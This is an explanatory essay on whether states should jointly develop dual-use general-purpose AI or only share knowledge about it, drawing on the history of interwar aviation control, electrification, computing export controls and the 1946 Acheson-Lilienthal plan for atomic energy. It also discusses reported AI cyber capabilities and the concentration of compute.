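# Dual-use general-purpose AI: should states develop it jointly or only share knowledge about it?

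## What is the difference between developing AI jointly and sharing knowledge about it?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of mental work, such as writing, programming, translation and scientific analysis, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A company trains such a model once, at great cost, and very many people and organisations, including armed forces, then use it for their own purposes. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists military planning, intelligence gathering, target recognition and offensive cyber operations among the uses that states have begun to explore.

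Governments that worry about this overlap can cooperate in two broad ways. Under joint development, states pool money, people or machines to explore, design or use AI, and they make decisions together. Under knowledge sharing, they exchange findings, methods, test results or warnings, but each continues to build and control its own systems. Many arrangements fall somewhere between the two, so people who favour "cooperation on AI" may have quite different arrangements in mind.

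### Dual use and general purpose

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, but notes that some regulators define the term more broadly. American rules on pathogen research, for instance, apply it to work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment. The broader definition covers use by individual criminals as well as armies, but relations between states mostly concern military use.

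A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, and it is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Hickey recounts that electrified warships ran faster, communicated better and evaded detection more easily than ships without electricity. Some dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Enriched uranium fuels reactors and bombs but has few other uses, so a government can restrict it without disturbing most of the economy. A government that restricts AI in the same way holds back its own hospitals, banks and software firms as well as its rivals' armies.

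Even before a model exists, the data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) can serve civilian or military purposes. A cluster of chips that simulates the climate can also simulate a military campaign. After training, a model that helps with medical diagnosis could be adapted to battlefield triage, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. Hickey gives these examples to illustrate what is possible. An army would still have to test the model under military conditions, connect it to military hardware and make it work with its existing defence systems, but this takes much less work than converting older, narrower AI.

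One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. When they gave models a set of flaws from the Firefox browser, an earlier Anthropic model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic did not train the model for this. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

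The company was evaluating its own product, but outsiders reached similar findings. The British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

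The case involves the distinction between attack and defence as well as the one between military and civilian use. A hospital and an air force may run the same operating system, so a tool that finds its flaws can protect both or expose both, depending on who uses it first. Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders before anyone else, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners, alongside more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, but concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if laboratories release the models carelessly.

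### A ladder of options

The possible arrangements between states form a rough ladder, from those that ask little of a government to those that ask a great deal.

1. Exchanging published science. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. In papers on AI safety, China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017.
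2. Exchanging safety methods, test results and warnings. The AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview belongs here: a British public body tested an American company's model and published the results, which other governments could read without obtaining the model.
3. Shared access, which means letting another state use a system without giving it the knowledge needed to build one. The nearest example is Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced in June that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, could use Mythos Preview if they met its security requirements. Here a company granted the access, after working with the US government, and the recipients were mostly operators and suppliers of critical infrastructure.
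4. Pooled research. The American and British AI safety institutes ran a joint research and testing exercise, in which the two bodies worked on one task instead of swapping reports on two.
5. Joint design and training of a model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies combine their compute, researchers and data to train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general ability at the time.
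6. Joint ownership and operation. The same blueprint goes on to this: members would govern the partnership collectively, have guaranteed access to its models, and rely as little as possible on machines in other countries.
7. A joint monopoly. One multinational laboratory would have the sole right to train models above an agreed size, and every member would forbid such training elsewhere, by its own companies too. No laboratory of this kind exists.

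A state can use a system, know how to build it, or have a say over what happens to it, and it can gain any one of these without first gaining the others. A water company in Project Glasswing can use Mythos Preview but could not build it. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Soviet engineers learned how the devices work but gained no control over American warheads. A small country that helped fund a joint training project might have a vote on the model but too few engineers to repeat the work at home.

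On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed the grounds but said that it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 1 July and added that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. According to Fortune (2026), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the interval ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign government whose agencies relied on the models would have had no say in the suspension or the terms on which access returned.

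Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of cooperation: coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue shared goals jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed their intent to guide AI towards good uses, counts as coordination because each signatory was left to act on it alone. The American and British testing exercise counts as collaboration. They acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful because it does not coincide with the line between sharing knowledge and building AI. Two governments can collaborate closely on developing a test while only sharing knowledge about the models themselves.

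### Who holds the technology now

Private companies build frontier models and own most of the computing power used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Two governments that signed a treaty to pool their AI would therefore have to buy it, contract for it, or use the law to compel its owners to provide it. The June order shows that the US government can make a company withhold a model within hours, but it isn't evidence that the government could make a company hand its engineers and trade secrets to a foreign partnership, which would be a much larger demand.

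AI compute is just as unevenly distributed among countries. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75% in November 2025, with 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's work, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only a tenth of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and because of export controls.

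The two figures for China, 15% and then 10%, come from different methods, so they don't show a decline. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty is too small to change the ranking of the countries.

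So a joint project without the United States starts with perhaps a quarter of the world's AI hardware, divided among states that include China. If the United States joins, it supplies most of the hardware and may expect to make most of the decisions. Even the United States depends on others, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Skill is spread more widely than hardware. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, because it includes people who left those countries long ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

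Some of the technology is already beyond anyone's control. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, longer than the four months it had found for general ability in May. Even so, six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly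 $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, since the fix shows where to look, but Anthropic had kept its own model off the market because of this kind of work.

No treaty can recall weights that people have downloaded. States that fear the spread of dangerous abilities can still decide how to treat the newest few months of progress and what companies do not publish with the weights, such as training methods and data. Published weights are another case of use without know-how, because a state can run and adapt the model but does not learn from the weights how to make the next one. The gap of a few months may also widen. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once such models become dangerous enough. If the agencies succeeded, a state without its own frontier model would depend much more on what others chose to share.

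### Four tests

Any arrangement on the ladder can be judged by four questions, and a good answer to one may come at the expense of another.

Rivals may arm or strike by mistake if they misread each other's civilian AI as preparation for war, or preparation for war as civilian AI. How far an agreement can prevent this depends partly on distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It also depends on integration, meaning how widely the technology is used in both spheres. The more integrated the technology is, the more an inspector might learn beyond what the agreement covers.

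Joint training spreads dangerous ability to every partner that takes a full part in it. Safety research can also spread such ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. This method improved both safety and performance.

The civilian benefit has to be delivered, and finding security flaws doesn't deliver it until they are repaired. By June 2026, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and repairing them.

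The last question is whether states will join and stay. The country with three-quarters of the compute needs partners least. States with a twentieth or less need them most, but Abecassis and colleagues say such states must choose between dependency, if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and weakness, if they hold back. Shared access does fairly well on the second question, because the recipient never learns to build the system. It does worse on the last, because a government that accepts it has to plan for another letter like the one sent at 5:21 p.m.

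## What do aviation, electricity and computing suggest about joint development?

Governments debated joint ownership of aviation at Geneva in 1932 and at Chicago in 1944, and rejected it both times. Their reasons are the closest substitute for a test of joint development from before the atomic age. Governments never debated electricity or computing on that scale. Electricity is still a useful case because it took about half a century to change armed forces, so scholars can follow the whole process. Computing is useful because Western governments restricted sales of machines to their rivals while engineers openly published the standards that connect those machines.

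### The airliner as a bomber

After the First World War, many people in Britain believed that bombers could win the next war within days or weeks by attacking cities until the population forced its government to surrender. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) traces how this theory of the "knock-out blow" led to calls for international control of aircraft. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, if not very hopefully, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

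Abolishing air forces would not have been enough to prevent bombing, because airliners could also carry bombs. P.R.C. Groves, a former British air adviser at Geneva, pointed this out in 1922. He wanted Britain to subsidise its airlines in peacetime so that they could supply a huge bomber fleet in war. According to *The Shape of Things to Come* (Zaidi, 2021), supporters of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, instead argued that because civil aircraft could so easily become military ones, an international body should control both.

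France brought a detailed plan of this kind to the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Under the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932), no country could let its citizens build or fly civil aircraft above a certain weight. Only an international air transport service under the League could operate heavier ones, and the League could requisition them at any time. Countries would hand over their heaviest bombers to the League for an international air force. They could keep medium-weight military aircraft only if they promised them to the League for action against an aggressor and accepted permanent inspection. They could keep light military aircraft unconditionally. The French left every weight limit blank for experts to fill in.

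The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (April 1932) explains why the French delegation preferred international ownership of airliners to a treaty limit on their size. A strict limit would hold back a useful form of transport, but if airliners stayed in national hands without one, every air force would have to keep pace with its neighbours' airlines. Under international ownership, airliners could grow as large as the traffic required without giving any one country a reserve of bombers. International Air Transport Unions would own the aircraft, choose the routes and divide orders fairly among the members' factories. International companies would fly the routes with pilots from the member states, and the airfields would stay in national hands.

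Supporters of joint AI development can make much the same argument. A cap on training large models would hold back medicine and science along with weapons, whereas a jointly owned model could keep improving without giving one country an advantage.

Holman describes how private campaigners worked out further details. The journalist Jonathan Griffin publicised a scheme for a single company, World Airways, that would own the world's aircraft and draw no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Post offices would sell its shares to the public. The company could not insure its aircraft against war, so ordinary shareholders everywhere would lose money if war broke out. Philip Noel Baker, a British scholar of international relations, proposed a League air force of a thousand fighters for Europe, based in smaller countries such as Sweden and Spain, where no powerful government could seize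 them. He put the cost at £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on its national air forces.

### Why Geneva refused

The conference as a whole stalled over French demands for security and German demands for military equality. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* reports that Germany then left both the conference and the League in October 1933. The plan for civil aviation was already in trouble. In February 1933 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*. In April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly declared that the difficulties outside Europe were "insuperable".

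Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that he knew of no other government that had openly opposed international control, but that the rest had not agreed to it either because nobody had produced a practical scheme (Hansard, 1934). He added that governments generally accepted that they could not abolish military aviation without an effective way to prevent the misuse of civil aircraft. Dual use therefore made disarmament depend on an agreement about airliners, which countries could not reach.

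Sovereignty was another obstacle. The Spectator (1932), a British weekly, objected that the French plan implied an armed super-state, and doubted that France would accept one. The French delegation in effect replied, in its April memorandum, that internationalising civil aviation did not affect the essential rights of states. But its own February proposals had called for compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of an aggressor, and had described the plan as "unthinkable" without such measures. The Spectator's argument was stronger, because someone had to decide when the League's aircraft would fly and against whom, and a state that lost the vote might see its own former bombers sent against its cities. Helena Swanwick, a British pacifist, feared that a state expecting to lose might attack first.

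Some also doubted that France was sincere. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French foreign ministry's archives for a contemporary's claim that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all". In Britain, the Air Ministry wanted to keep bombers, partly to police the empire, and the Air League, a lobby group, campaigned against international control. Noel Baker blamed these "air interests" for much of the failure, although the Air League's influence is hard to measure. Public support was not enough either. The Labour Party promised an international air police force in its 1935 manifesto but lost the election.

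### Chicago and the settlement that lasted

Australia and New Zealand revived the idea in an agreement of January 1944, which called for an international authority to own and operate the aircraft on the main international routes. They had little hope of success. *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944) shows that by September the Australian Government knew that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the authority, and believed that China did too.

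They presented it anyway at the conference in Chicago, where 54 nations met from 1 November to 7 December 1944, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. Brazil moved an amendment that endorsed international ownership as an objective but called it premature. In his cable home, *Drakeford to Forde*, the Australian delegate Drakeford (1944) reported that the amendment passed on a voice vote, with a number of other states also dissenting. A newspaper account, *Aviation Control*, says that only Australia and New Zealand voted against it. Drakeford had an interest in making the defeat look respectable, so it is uncertain how much support he had. He also reported that Afghanistan and, to the conference's surprise, France had spoken for the plan. France then asked the conference to examine joint operation on even one main route, to convince the world that it could work, but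 the chairman ruled the request out of order.

Both sides of the debate had commercial interests. *Wings for Peace* (Zaidi, 2021) shows that British advocates of a powerful international organisation also wanted to protect British aviation from American competition. In the United States, officials, the aviation industry and most internationalists wanted as little regulation as possible, which suited a country that expected its airlines to do well. The states that argued for pooling were mostly those that expected to be weaker without it. Their proposals may still have been good, but the strongest state had little reason to accept them.

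The Chicago Convention confirmed each state's sovereignty over its airspace and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common standards in areas such as pilots' licences, navigation and accident investigation. Governments trade the right to fly particular routes in bilateral agreements, which usually require a country's own citizens to own and control its airlines. According to Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80*, this framework still governs international flight.

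The convention also permits countries to run airlines together. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish carriers formed Scandinavian Airlines in 1946, so close neighbours could run an airline jointly even though countries had refused to do so worldwide. But the Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, so for about 25 years one of the two strongest military powers was outside even the shared technical rules.

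Passengers benefited greatly from this arrangement, but it did almost nothing to reduce military danger. The convention covers only civil aircraft. The United Nations Charter provided for national air force units that the UN could call on, but no UN air force was ever formed (Zaidi, 2021, *Technological Internationalism*). After August 1945, people who had campaigned for international control of aircraft turned their attention to atomic energy.

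The forecast behind the interwar plans was also partly wrong. Bombing killed enormous numbers of civilians in the Second World War, but, as Holman points out, aircraft alone could not bring victory in the way that Groves and others had predicted. Noel Baker himself had expected converted airliners to be much inferior to specialised fighters. If governments had adopted the French plan, they would have built a permanent institution around an estimate of the danger that a few years of war overturned. Current forecasts of AI's military effects could also be too high or too low, so a joint body would need a way to revise its rules, as ICAO does with its technical standards.

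### Electricity and the advantage of spreading a technology

Engineers agreed on common electrical standards through an international commission founded in 1906, and European countries later linked their power grids, but governments did not treat joint ownership of electricity as a way to keep the peace. Electricity is instead relevant to the question of where the military benefit of a jointly developed general-purpose technology would end up.

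Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces directly, through a wide range of military uses, and indirectly, by raising the productivity of the industries that supply them. Both effects take a long time, because factories and military units must reorganise, train people and invent complementary equipment. The first dynamo for industrial use appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

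Armed forces electrified piece by piece in much the same way. French defenders used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870, and by 1898 the forts of New York harbour had dynamos to power their searchlights. The American government bought 1,300 telephone sets for military use in 1905. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central electrical control. Radio followed, along with jamming and the interception of enemy signals, which helped defeat German submarines in the First World War. None of these uses transformed warfare by itself, and few people could have predicted them.

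Russia illustrates the difference between having a device and being able to exploit the technology. Its forces pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during the war with Japan. Yet Russia's electrical industry was weak, and by Ding and Dafoe's calculation its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, by contrast, have argued that technologies driven by private firms spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so narrow military gaps. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having the technology. A laggard can obtain a device quickly, but needs much longer to train the engineers and rebuild the organisations that make full use of it.

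Ding extended the argument to whole economies in a later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the United States gained on its rivals by using machine tools widely and training many mechanical engineers, although Germany led in important branches of science. Computing followed a similar pattern. Ding and Dafoe cite research showing that the United States gained more productivity from computers than its industrial rivals did, partly because its universities adjusted better to the demand for new skills.

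If this is right, a joint laboratory that develops an excellent model gives its members only part of what they need. Each would still have to train engineers, open up its data, and reorganise its hospitals, firms and ministries. Members already good at making these changes would gain the most, whatever their share of the costs. Several mid-sized economies might do better to use existing models and spend part of a joint budget on training people and adopting the technology.

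But a country needs reliable access to a technology to spread it. If a government had built its services on the two models Anthropic switched off in June 2026, its adoption plans would have been of little use. A joint project can therefore make sense as a way to secure supply, even if invention is not the main source of national advantage. Securing supply is a narrower aim than winning a technological race, and it may not require the best model in the world.

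If, as Ding argues, military strength comes from a broad base of skilled people and productive firms, sharing knowledge may not be the safe option. Years of teaching, open publication and technical advice may strengthen a rival's armed forces more than the sale of a few advanced machines would. The effect is slow and mixed up with ordinary economic growth, and a government could hardly prevent it without giving up most of the civilian benefit.

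### Computing: restricted machines and open standards

From around 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Member governments met in Paris, agreed by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, and enforced them through their own laws. The lists included computers above certain levels of performance, which members raised as ordinary commercial machines improved. The allies cooperated closely to withhold a dual-use technology from rivals, but each member continued to build its own.

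The Soviet Union responded partly by copying. At the end of the 1960s it chose the design of the IBM System/360 as the basis for its main family of computers, but it still fell further behind. CoCom probably contributed, but so did central planning and weak civilian demand, and their effects are hard to separate. Some companies in CoCom countries also got around the controls. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied their computer controls.

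During the same decades, the American military paid for the research that led to the internet, and its researchers published much of what they learned. From 1969 the engineers of ARPANET, the Defense Department's experimental network, circulated their designs as open documents called Requests for Comments. In a 1974 journal article, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn described a method for connecting different networks. The method became TCP/IP, the rules by which computers on the internet exchange data. The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as its standard and moved ARPANET to it in January 1983. Anyone could write software that followed the rules, and armed forces, banks and universities did so on their own equipment. China made its first full connection to the internet in April 1994, a few weeks after CoCom disbanded.

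So knowledge about a technology of great military importance spread across the world without joint ownership or a common budget. The civilian benefit was immense, but the spread also created military risks. Open standards don't restrict who uses them or for what, and a shared network gave spies and armed forces a route into one another's systems.

A communication standard becomes more valuable to its inventors when other people adopt it, and so does a rule about how pilots approach a runway. The internet is therefore good evidence that states would share things like test formats, incident reports and rules for how AI agents identify themselves. It is weak evidence that a leading state or company would publish the methods behind its best models, because the owner of a better training method gains most while nobody else has it.

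### How far the comparisons hold

Three technologies are a small sample, and writers choose such examples already knowing how they turned out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the failed plans to control atomic energy, suggest that aviation may be the next best analogy after the atom. They also warn that one historical episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they focus more on how people reasoned than on the final outcome. The same caution applies to Geneva, where Germany's departure in October 1933 might have defeated any plan, good or bad. The joint declaration of the previous April is better evidence, because in it four governments, including two great powers outside Europe, judged the idea of international control itself.

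Ding and Dafoe would not count aviation as a general-purpose technology, because aircraft have a limited range of uses, although some scholars do. If Ding and Dafoe are right, aviation should have been an easier case than AI. The French plan had to cover only large aircraft, which were hard to hide and which most of the economy could do without.

AI also differs from all three in who holds it. IBM dominated the market for large computers in the 1960s, but its machines stood in its customers' buildings and kept working when relations soured. Frontier models mostly run on machines owned by a few companies, which can cut off users' access over the network. These few companies and their governments could in principle agree on a joint project more easily than the dozens of delegations at Geneva, but they would also give up the most.

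The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be speed. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people did the research. AI systems can now do a growing share of AI research themselves, and no earlier technology could speed up its own development to that extent. The long delays in Ding and Dafoe's history are therefore an unreliable guide to timing. Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits as soon as its training ended, whereas factories had to be rebuilt to make full use of electricity. An army would still need years to reorganise itself around AI, but cyberattacks may not require that reorganisation. Faster progress might also let a leader widen its lead, which would make a share in that lead more valuable to everyone else and harder for the leader to give up. That has not clearly happened yet, since the best open-weight models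 remain only months behind.

Despite these differences, the lessons that do not depend on timing still apply. A state that expects to win has little reason to share its advantage, and this is at least as true of AI as it was of American aviation in 1944. Cooperation on civilian uses does not restrain armed forces unless the agreement covers them too. Neither ICAO nor the internet's standards covered them, and both still worked well for civilians. A country also needs the capacity to use a technology widely, whether it builds the technology alone, builds it with others or buys it. There is much less evidence on whether joint operation between rivals would work once it had begun. France asked the conference to try it on a single route, which would have provided some evidence, but the conference never did.

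## Why was joint ownership of atomic energy proposed, and what came instead?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body control the world's uranium and run every nuclear plant that could help make a weapon. Its advisers had drawn up the underlying plan after concluding that letting each country develop atomic energy under inspection could not prevent an atomic war.

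James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had set up a committee in January under Dean Acheson, one of his senior officials, which gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed. The other three were senior executives of a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the consultants started with very different views, visited the wartime plants and agreed on the essentials of a plan after a month. The whole task, including the writing, took just over seven weeks. Most people now call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

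### Why a ban with inspectors would fail

The consultants first tried to make a plan work that would outlaw the bomb, let every country use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check. This was difficult because peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both begin with uranium ore and may need enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. A reactor that supplies heat or power can also make plutonium, another bomb material. Finding a mine, an enrichment plant or a reactor would therefore not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to establish what the owner meant to do with the product, and the owner might change its mind later.

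Adequate inspection would also have required a very large staff. Inspectors would have had to watch every route from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant of the type then used. They would have checked accounts and instruments, questioned employees of every rank, and tracked where scientists, and probably students, worked.

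Few good scientists would want to work as inspectors. The consultants thought the job might appeal to the sort of man who had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Foreign inspectors with special privileges would search factories and learn trade secrets, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Every visit would also imply that the host government might be lying. Even with inspections, governments that suspected one another would still have a motive to start secret work of their own.

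The consultants still considered inspection vital, but they wanted to change what countries were allowed to do so that the inspectors' task would be small enough to manage.

### From motives to facts

Uranium seemed to make joint ownership possible. It is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Thorium can be converted into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only under unusual conditions, so whoever controlled the ore would control everything that depended on it.

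The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, and build and run enrichment plants and large reactors that made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. States and companies would lose the legal right to do any of these things.

Under this monopoly, inspectors would no longer have to work out a government's intentions. If a government opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a violation, and other governments could act without evidence that the ore was going into bombs. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". They admitted that a government might hide a single operation, but they thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, would need too many large and unusual undertakings to conceal.

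This argument for joint ownership requires little trust between states. Even hostile governments would benefit from a clear warning, as long as the dangerous steps were few, large and easy to recognise.

The Authority's plants had to be in some country, and that country could seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants by force, so they wanted it to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. A government that seized those on its own territory would then know that its rivals had similar ones on theirs. In 1946 all the main plants were in the United States, and other countries had only American assurances. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Authority would have given other countries perhaps a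 year's warning, but could not have stopped a determined government.

### Why inspectors had to do research

An agency that only inspected would soon know less about the technology than the people it was inspecting, and its inspectors could not search effectively for a plant that used a method unknown to them. The consultants gave the example of the American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were huge and used vast amounts of electricity. They expected that such plants would probably always be large, but wrote that "it is not a law of nature", and the people responsible for preventing atomic war needed to learn of any better method first. Their worry proved justified when engineers developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with far less power. Both Pakistan and Iran built centrifuge plants in secret.

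Research would also make the Authority easier to staff, since able scientists would want to join an organisation at the front of a new field. It would make inspection less offensive too, because the Authority's engineers would inspect a national reactor while visiting to advise on running it. The right to enter would come with the reactor's licence and the lease on its fuel. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to visit, it might present its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

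Part of this argument would also support a much weaker body, since an inspectorate with good laboratories can follow a field without owning the industry. Barnard and colleagues proposed ownership because they believed that the controllers had to know the operations as thoroughly as the operators did, and that people gain such knowledge by designing and running plants. Under their plan, the Authority would become the world's leading centre of knowledge about the bomb, and its staff, drawn from every major power, could take what they learned home. Barnard and colleagues accepted this risk because they did not expect secrecy to last. On most estimates, other countries would catch up within five to twenty years anyway.

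### What states could keep, and the hope of denaturing

The consultants wanted to internationalise only the dangerous activities. They classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the ore, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon itself. Governments, universities and companies could do the rest, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, with some supervision, operating certain power reactors. The Authority would have to keep revising the boundary as knowledge advanced.

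Those power reactors depended on denaturing, in which the Authority would mix plutonium or uranium-235 with another form of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot separate. The mixture would still work as fuel but would not readily explode. Barnard and colleagues thought that a government that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. They therefore expected about half of all atomic power to be open to national and private companies. The other half would come from the Authority's own plants, which would generate power as they made the fuel.

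Because the details were secret, many readers thought denaturing was a stronger safeguard than it was. In April twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, explained its limits in a press release (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). A country would need one to three years to build a plant and remove the added material, but only months if it already had a secret plant. In some cases a denatured explosive would still make a bomb, though a much weaker one.

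Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is technically impossible. This is right about plutonium, since weapon designers can use plutonium from ordinary power reactors, but it is too sweeping about uranium. Low-enriched uranium, which fuels most of today's power reactors, cannot make a practical bomb without further enrichment.

The error affected the whole compromise between joint ownership and national freedom, because if denatured plutonium was still dangerous, the Authority would have had to take over more of the power industry or accept much less warning time. Any plan to pool only the dangerous part of a technology also depends on being able to separate that part from the rest.

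### Plans that began with information

Other plans from these months started with the exchange of knowledge. On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, offered to share the basic science of atomic energy with all nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, explains that the three leaders would withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because building a reactor and building a bomb required much of the same information. They also called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946.

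Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, suggested a sequence of steps in the same month as the three leaders' declaration. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, a UN agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Inspection would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how, which countries would promise to use only for commercial purposes. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Every country would keep its own plants. The United States would give up little in the early exchanges and would get some evidence of whether other governments kept their word.

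The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed to release information in stages, but tied each stage to a task that the Authority was about to take over. Negotiators needed some theory at once to judge the plan. The Authority would receive most of the science when governments founded it, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

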